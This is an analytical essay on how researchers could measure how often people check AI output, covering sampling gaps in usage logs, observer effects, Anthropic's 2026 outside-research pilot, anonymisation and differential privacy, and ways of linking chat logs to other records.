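Many people will refuse to have their screens recorded, and they may check less than those who agree. Suppose researchers invite 1,250 people to get their 500. If they assume nothing about the 750 who declined, the true checking rate could be anywhere from 25% to 85%. The provider can test whether the volunteers are unusual, because it already has logs for everybody. In the example, the classifier flagged checking in 41% of the volunteers' conversations and 40% of all conversations. This similarity is reassuring, but it covers only checking that is visible in the logs. The volunteers could still differ from other users in how often they check elsewhere, such as by calling a lawyer.

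A participant's consent also doesn't cover everyone whose information is recorded. The manager's screen will show the supplier's terms and her lawyer's advice, and neither the supplier nor the lawyer has agreed to take part. If her employer runs the study, she may feel unable to refuse. If an outside group ran it and kept individual results from the employer, her consent would be more meaningful, and she would have less reason to act more diligent than usual.

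Some participants will check more because they know someone is watching. If people normally check 52% of the time but 62% when observed, the study will overestimate the rate by about 10 percentage points. A larger sample won't remove this bias, and the 4.5-point margin of error doesn't account for it, because the average bias is the same however many observations are collected.

Researchers can use the logs to check whether being recorded changes participants' behavior. If the classifier detects visible checking in 35% of their conversations in the month before the invitation and 41% during the recording, while the rate for other users stays the same, the recording has probably changed how participants behave. A stable rate among participants would be weaker evidence of no change, since they may do their extra checking outside the chat. Recording for several weeks and discarding the first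 few days might also help, if people get used to the camera.

Researchers could also choose conversations that have already ended, and only then ask permission to examine the document's version history and interview the person. The study couldn't have made people check more carefully, because they hadn't heard of it yet. But people forget, and a version history doesn't record reading, so this method will probably miss some checks. Researchers could randomly assign half the sample to live recording and half to this retrospective method. If live recording found a checking rate of 62% and the retrospective method found 50%, the ordinary rate would probably lie between them, provided that being watched only adds checks and forgetting only removes them.

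## Who is missing from the data, and who may examine it

A study that records 500 people at work can measure checking only among the users it could invite. The published usage studies all leave out some users, often those on business accounts, where an employer is most likely to require a second person to review the work.

### Missing accounts

For its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic sampled conversations from its Free, Pro and Max plans. It left out the Team and Enterprise plans, which organizations buy for their staff, and all API customers. If the manager with the supplier contract works at a company with an Enterprise plan, her conversation could not have been in the sample.

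Leaving out business accounts could greatly distort an estimate of how often people check AI output. Suppose 60% of AI output comes from personal accounts and 40% from business accounts, and people check 40% of the first kind and 80% of the second. The overall checking rate is 56%, but even a perfect study of personal accounts would give 40%. Without knowing the rate for business accounts, a reader could conclude only that the overall rate was between 24% and 64%.

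The real difference may be smaller, because many people do office work on personal accounts. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index classified 46% of consumer conversations as work, according to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026). An employee who drafts a contract on a personal Pro plan may still have to send it to the legal department.

The pilot's Claude Code sample was narrower still, because Anthropic drew it only from people on consumer plans who had given permission to use their data to improve its models. Developers who handle a client's confidential code have a good reason to refuse that permission, and they may also work under the strictest review rules. The sessions date from April and May, before auto mode became the default.

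The 2025 study of ChatGPT by Chatterji and colleagues has similar gaps. It left out business and education accounts, users under 18 and people who weren't logged in, according to a summary from the United Nations University.

Providers can study business accounts when they choose to. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) compares people who use OpenAI's Codex on personal accounts, on organizations' accounts and inside OpenAI. Google's ATLAS study of 15 million conversations includes traffic from the Gemini API, according to *What Google's new AI study tells us about how we really use AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). Contracts with customers may limit what a provider can share with outsiders, but they evidently don't always prevent it from publishing totals.

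### Occupations in the logs and in the workforce

Some occupations are far more common in usage logs than in the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, measure this with a simple ratio:

representation = share of conversations / share of employment

Computing and mathematical work accounts for 32% of consumer Claude conversations but 3.4% of US jobs. Food preparation accounts for 0.7% of conversations but 8.8% of jobs.

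Economists have used shares of AI conversations to score how exposed each occupation is to AI, and tested whether employment fell in the more exposed ones. Yin and Ogut ran such a test ten times on the same 13.1 million survey records, changing only the source of the conversation shares. The size of the estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9, and the effect changed sign when they switched from Anthropic's consumer data to its API data. After they reweighted the conversations to match the workforce, the effect shrank by 93% with Anthropic's data and by 42% with Microsoft Copilot's.

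Yin and Ogut attribute the reversal to differences between the two channels' users. That is probably part of the explanation, but Anthropic assigns conversations to occupations by task, not by the user's job, so a nurse who writes a Python script counts toward computing. People also use the API and the other channel for different tasks, and Yin and Ogut have no data to separate differences in tasks from differences in users.

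The mix of occupations would affect a checking rate in the same way. Suppose checking is visible in 20% of computing conversations and 8% of all others. The overall rate is then 11.8% if computing makes up 32% of the log, but 8.4% if it makes up 3.4%, its share of employment.

The lower figure describes a workforce in which every occupation uses AI equally, so it isn't necessarily the better one. To estimate how much AI *output* people check, an analyst should weight each occupation by how much output it gets from AI, across all providers. Programmers surely get far more than 3.4% of it, so weighting by employment would overcorrect. Calculating the right weights would require comparable figures from every provider.

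Surveys might supply those weights, but they disagree sharply with the logs. *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks* (Voss, 2026) reports that a working paper by Bick and colleagues found correlations as low as 0.10 between the tasks for which workers say they use AI and the tasks in OpenAI's and Microsoft's logs. One category, directing an organization's operations, covers 43% of workers and 0.0% of logged use. The "actual tasks" in Voss's title are workers' own reports. The disagreement may come partly from faulty memory, from users missing from the logs, or from how tasks are labeled. For example, a manager who asks for help with a staff rota is running operations, but a classifier may label the request as scheduling.

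### The AI Observatory

Outsiders have little to compare the companies' figures with. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, an MIT Technology Review article, Guo quotes Stanford doctoral student Anka Reuel: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

Reuel and Shayne Longpre lead the AI Observatory, a project that tries to provide such a source. Their paper, *The AI Observatory: A Public Measure of Real-World AI Use*, combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, all collected with users' consent. The conversations took place between 2023 and 2025 and involve about 5,000 people and 52 models. The researchers labeled the conversations for 145 features, such as topic and style of interaction, and released the labels but not the chats.

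They also applied the method Anthropic has used to select work-related conversations, and it removed 48% of the collection. MINT Research reports that health and relationships came up in 44.2% of the removed conversations, compared with 31.2% in "Anthropic's analysis". Harassment and hate came up in 27.5%, compared with 5.66%. It is unclear whether the second figure in each pair describes the conversations the filter kept or Anthropic's own data, so the direction of these gaps is more reliable than their size.

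A checking rate based on work conversations therefore leaves out many questions people might take to a doctor or a friend. But the 48% applies to the Observatory's collection, not to Claude's traffic. Anthropic also doesn't always use the filter, and its January Economic Index included personal and educational conversations. Anthropic told Guo that its reports address its research teams' specific questions and that independent research matters.

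The Observatory is too small and too old to settle much about current use. Its newest conversations are from 2025, before many people began handing whole tasks to agents. People may also hold back their most sensitive chats when they donate data. WildChat, one of the seven sources, offered its chatbots on a site for machine-learning developers. *AI Fiction in the Wild* and WildChat's creators both guess that its users tend to be more technically literate than average.

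Claude is especially hard to study from public data. In the release of ShareChat that Biswas and Lin downloaded, only 911 of the 129,584 conversations (0.7%) were with Claude, and they excluded those from their analysis because of differences in format. Newer collections can at least be more current. The maintainers of *sharetrawl*, a set of publicly shared chats, update it weekly and say that other public datasets lag live traffic by 6 to 12 months.

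Researchers can use public data to test whether a classifier recognizes a check in the text, or whether a topic is as common as a company reports. They can't use it to corroborate a figure for total checking, because a donated transcript, like the provider's copy, doesn't show what the user does after the conversation ends.

### What the pilot gave outsiders

Anthropic believes its pilot was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR took part. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code.

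Work began in February 2026. Each group wrote a proposal and a set of facets, and Anthropic's staff helped adapt the facets so the tool could run them. After test runs on WildChat, the groups revised their facets again, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Anthropic then ran the studies on its own servers. After its staff reviewed the clusters, the groups had about 60 days to analyze the results and share a first write-up.

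Anthropic could object to a write-up on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, confidential company information, and research accuracy. Otherwise the groups were free to publish whatever they found, including results inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic asked for some corrections to descriptions of its method.

Anthropic altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, covering 3.0% to 4.3% of conversations. It says it redacted descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, but not of what they were trying to do, and it gave the researchers a brief reason for each redaction. The Oxford figure excludes the facet Anthropic withheld entirely. Redactions on this scale would barely affect an estimate of how often people check AI output.

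The groups controlled the questions and conclusions, but Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, drew the samples, paid for the runs and had the final say on what data to share. Anthropic says it didn't steer the studies toward flattering results, and the Stanford group raised the possibility that human oversight weakens when stakes are high. But a group that suspected the engagement labels were wrong couldn't read the conversations to check.

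Anthropic has published the exact outputs that the groups received, so other researchers can reanalyze them but can't use them to investigate a new question. If nobody wrote a facet about whether users compared the answer with a source, the released data can't show whether they did.

More groups could join if the process were faster. Anthropic says the pilot is slow and resource-intensive because of its safeguards, chiefly the legal and privacy reviews. Only the Stanford group had finished its write-up when Anthropic described the pilot in August, six months after the partnerships began. The company is still deciding how many studies it can support, and has invited researchers to register their interest.

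### Anonymous data and linked data

The data that Anthropic releases from these studies must be anonymous. Anthropic's threat model, which sets out the privacy attacks the company tries to prevent, uses three tests from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board. The data must contain no combination of details unique to one person, nobody should be able to match it to information about the same person held elsewhere, and it must not support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual.

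A study of checking has to match conversations to other records, and the second test rules out any release that allows this. A release that passes can't show, for example, whether the manager's lawyer reviewed the clause, because a researcher would have to match the manager's conversation to her email or contract to find out.

But Anthropic applies these tests to the data it publishes, not to its internal handling of user data. Someone with access to both records could match them in a secure place, count how many clauses a lawyer had reviewed, and publish only the total. So the conflict is mainly about who matches the records and how small the published groups are.

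Small groups are a problem even without linking. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, where a reader can subtract to find that one had high frustration. Anthropic treats this as harmless unless it exposes an identifiable person. But if the table covered 100 contracts from one company's legal department and showed that staff had checked 99 of them, colleagues might easily guess who hadn't checked the last one.

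Anthropic hired the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to test the pilot's data before release. It gave the lab two weeks, its threat model, the clusters it planned to publish, and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. The team couldn't identify any users and found no violation of the threat model. It did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording.

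This is reassuring about the release the team tested, though a longer or better-funded attack might have found more. It provides little evidence about linked data, because the release contained none.

In response, Anthropic plans to "substantially" raise the minimum number of users in a cluster. That should improve privacy, but it will also hide more of the rare kinds of checking. If the minimum were 1,000 users in a study of 250,000 conversations, any behavior found in fewer than 0.4% of conversations would disappear from the results.

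A minimum size also offers limited protection against an attacker who plants conversations. If a cluster needs 50 accounts, an attacker with 49 could in principle fill the rest of a cluster around one target's conversation, and the description would then be about only one real person. Anthropic considers this possible but impractical. It publishes the sampling window only after a study, and the planted conversations would have to be sampled, fall into the same cluster as the target's and pass review. The target's conversation would also have to be sampled, which has a 0.1% chance of happening if a study draws one conversation in a thousand.

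Following the same people over time would weaken these defenses, because the target would stay in the sample and the first report would reveal who or what the study was following. Anthropic argues that combining its current studies wouldn't help an attacker much, since each has its own random sample and time window. It says it would revisit that conclusion if it ever supported longitudinal research. Fresh monthly samples can show whether visible checking is falling overall, but not whether the same users check less as they gain experience.

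Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee than a minimum size. It requires that, for any possible result,

probability with her data ≤ e^ε × probability without her data

and the same with the two sides swapped. The smaller the number ε, the less anyone can learn about her from the result. The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls every other conversation in the study. To achieve it for a count, a provider adds random noise, as OpenAI does for its Signals data. With ε = 1 and each person counted once, a standard kind of noise stays within three people of the truth 95% of the time.

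An error of three hardly matters in a count of 550 people who checked, but if 20 of a firm's 25 lawyers checked, the published count could easily be anything from 17 to 23. Repeated studies of the same people make this worse, because the values of ε add up. To keep the total at 1 over twelve monthly counts, each count would need an ε of 1/12, and its noise would grow to about 36 people in either direction.

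Written descriptions are harder to protect than counts because nobody can add noise to a sentence. A provider could count the keywords in a cluster, add noise to those counts, and have a model write the description from only the common keywords. The description would lose detail and might omit a check that users phrase in many different ways.

### Where researchers could join the records

A provider can link records itself, as Anthropic did when it matched survey answers to respondents' sessions. It has every user's log, so it can draw a random sample and compare users who answer a survey with those who don't. But outsiders would have to trust the result, and the provider doesn't have the manager's contract or her email to the lawyer.

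Providers can also publish group totals for others to match with other data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) releases data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries and suggests that researchers match them to other economic indicators. This avoids matching individuals, but it is a poor way to study whether people check AI output. If countries with more AI-drafted contracts had fewer contract disputes, the reason might be careful lawyers, better models or different courts.

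Researchers can collect chat logs from panels of volunteers instead of from the provider. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyzes 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 73,852 people in the United States shared over twelve months. Because the same people shared their chats for up to a year, researchers can follow changes in their behavior, which Anthropic's current design doesn't allow. Panels can also cover several companies. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 paid volunteers.

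Visible checking was rare in the Rutgers panel's conversations about politics. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of them and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. In 80% of disputes, they mostly asserted a view they already held and didn't seek evidence. Biswas and Lin counted any dispute toward their 28.7%, so that figure may include some disagreement of this kind, although people probably argue differently about politics than about a spreadsheet.

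A panel study can record what people do outside the chat if they agree to share that data. Pew Research Center (2025) examined about 2.5 million page visits by 900 US adults who had agreed to share a month of browsing data. Combined with chat histories, such data could show that someone asked ChatGPT about a tax deadline and then opened the tax authority's website. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes linking panel members' use of AI to indicators that their organizations already keep.

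Panel members choose to take part, however, and the more detailed the record, the harder it is to share with other researchers. The study of ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan used complete histories donated by participants. The researchers considered publishing the conversations, as WildChat does, but decided against it because WildChat contains single sessions from anonymous users. They released the labels for each conversation with the person's age, gender and country, but withheld the text. Other researchers can reanalyze those labels but can't check them against what people wrote.

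A secure research facility would let approved outside researchers work with individual records and take out only results that its staff had reviewed. The researchers could read a sample of conversations, find a badly worded question and rewrite it the same day. OpenAI has used a related arrangement, a data clean room, which released results only for groups of 100 or more users, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A checking rate for a random group of 100 users would have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 40% from 80%.

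The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) discussed researchers' access to usage data two years before Anthropic's pilot. MINT Research reports that the writer Anton Leicht now proposes requiring AI developers to share detailed usage data with statistical agencies. Many of these agencies have relevant experience linking tax, employment and survey records under confidentiality laws. They would be better able than a volunteer panel to include people who would never volunteer.

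Researchers would still need the employer's cooperation to study business accounts, because the employer holds the contract and the email. But they wouldn't need to see either. The employer could look up each sampled conversation in its own records and tell the facility only whether the output was used and whether someone reviewed it first. The lawyer's advice would stay with the employer.
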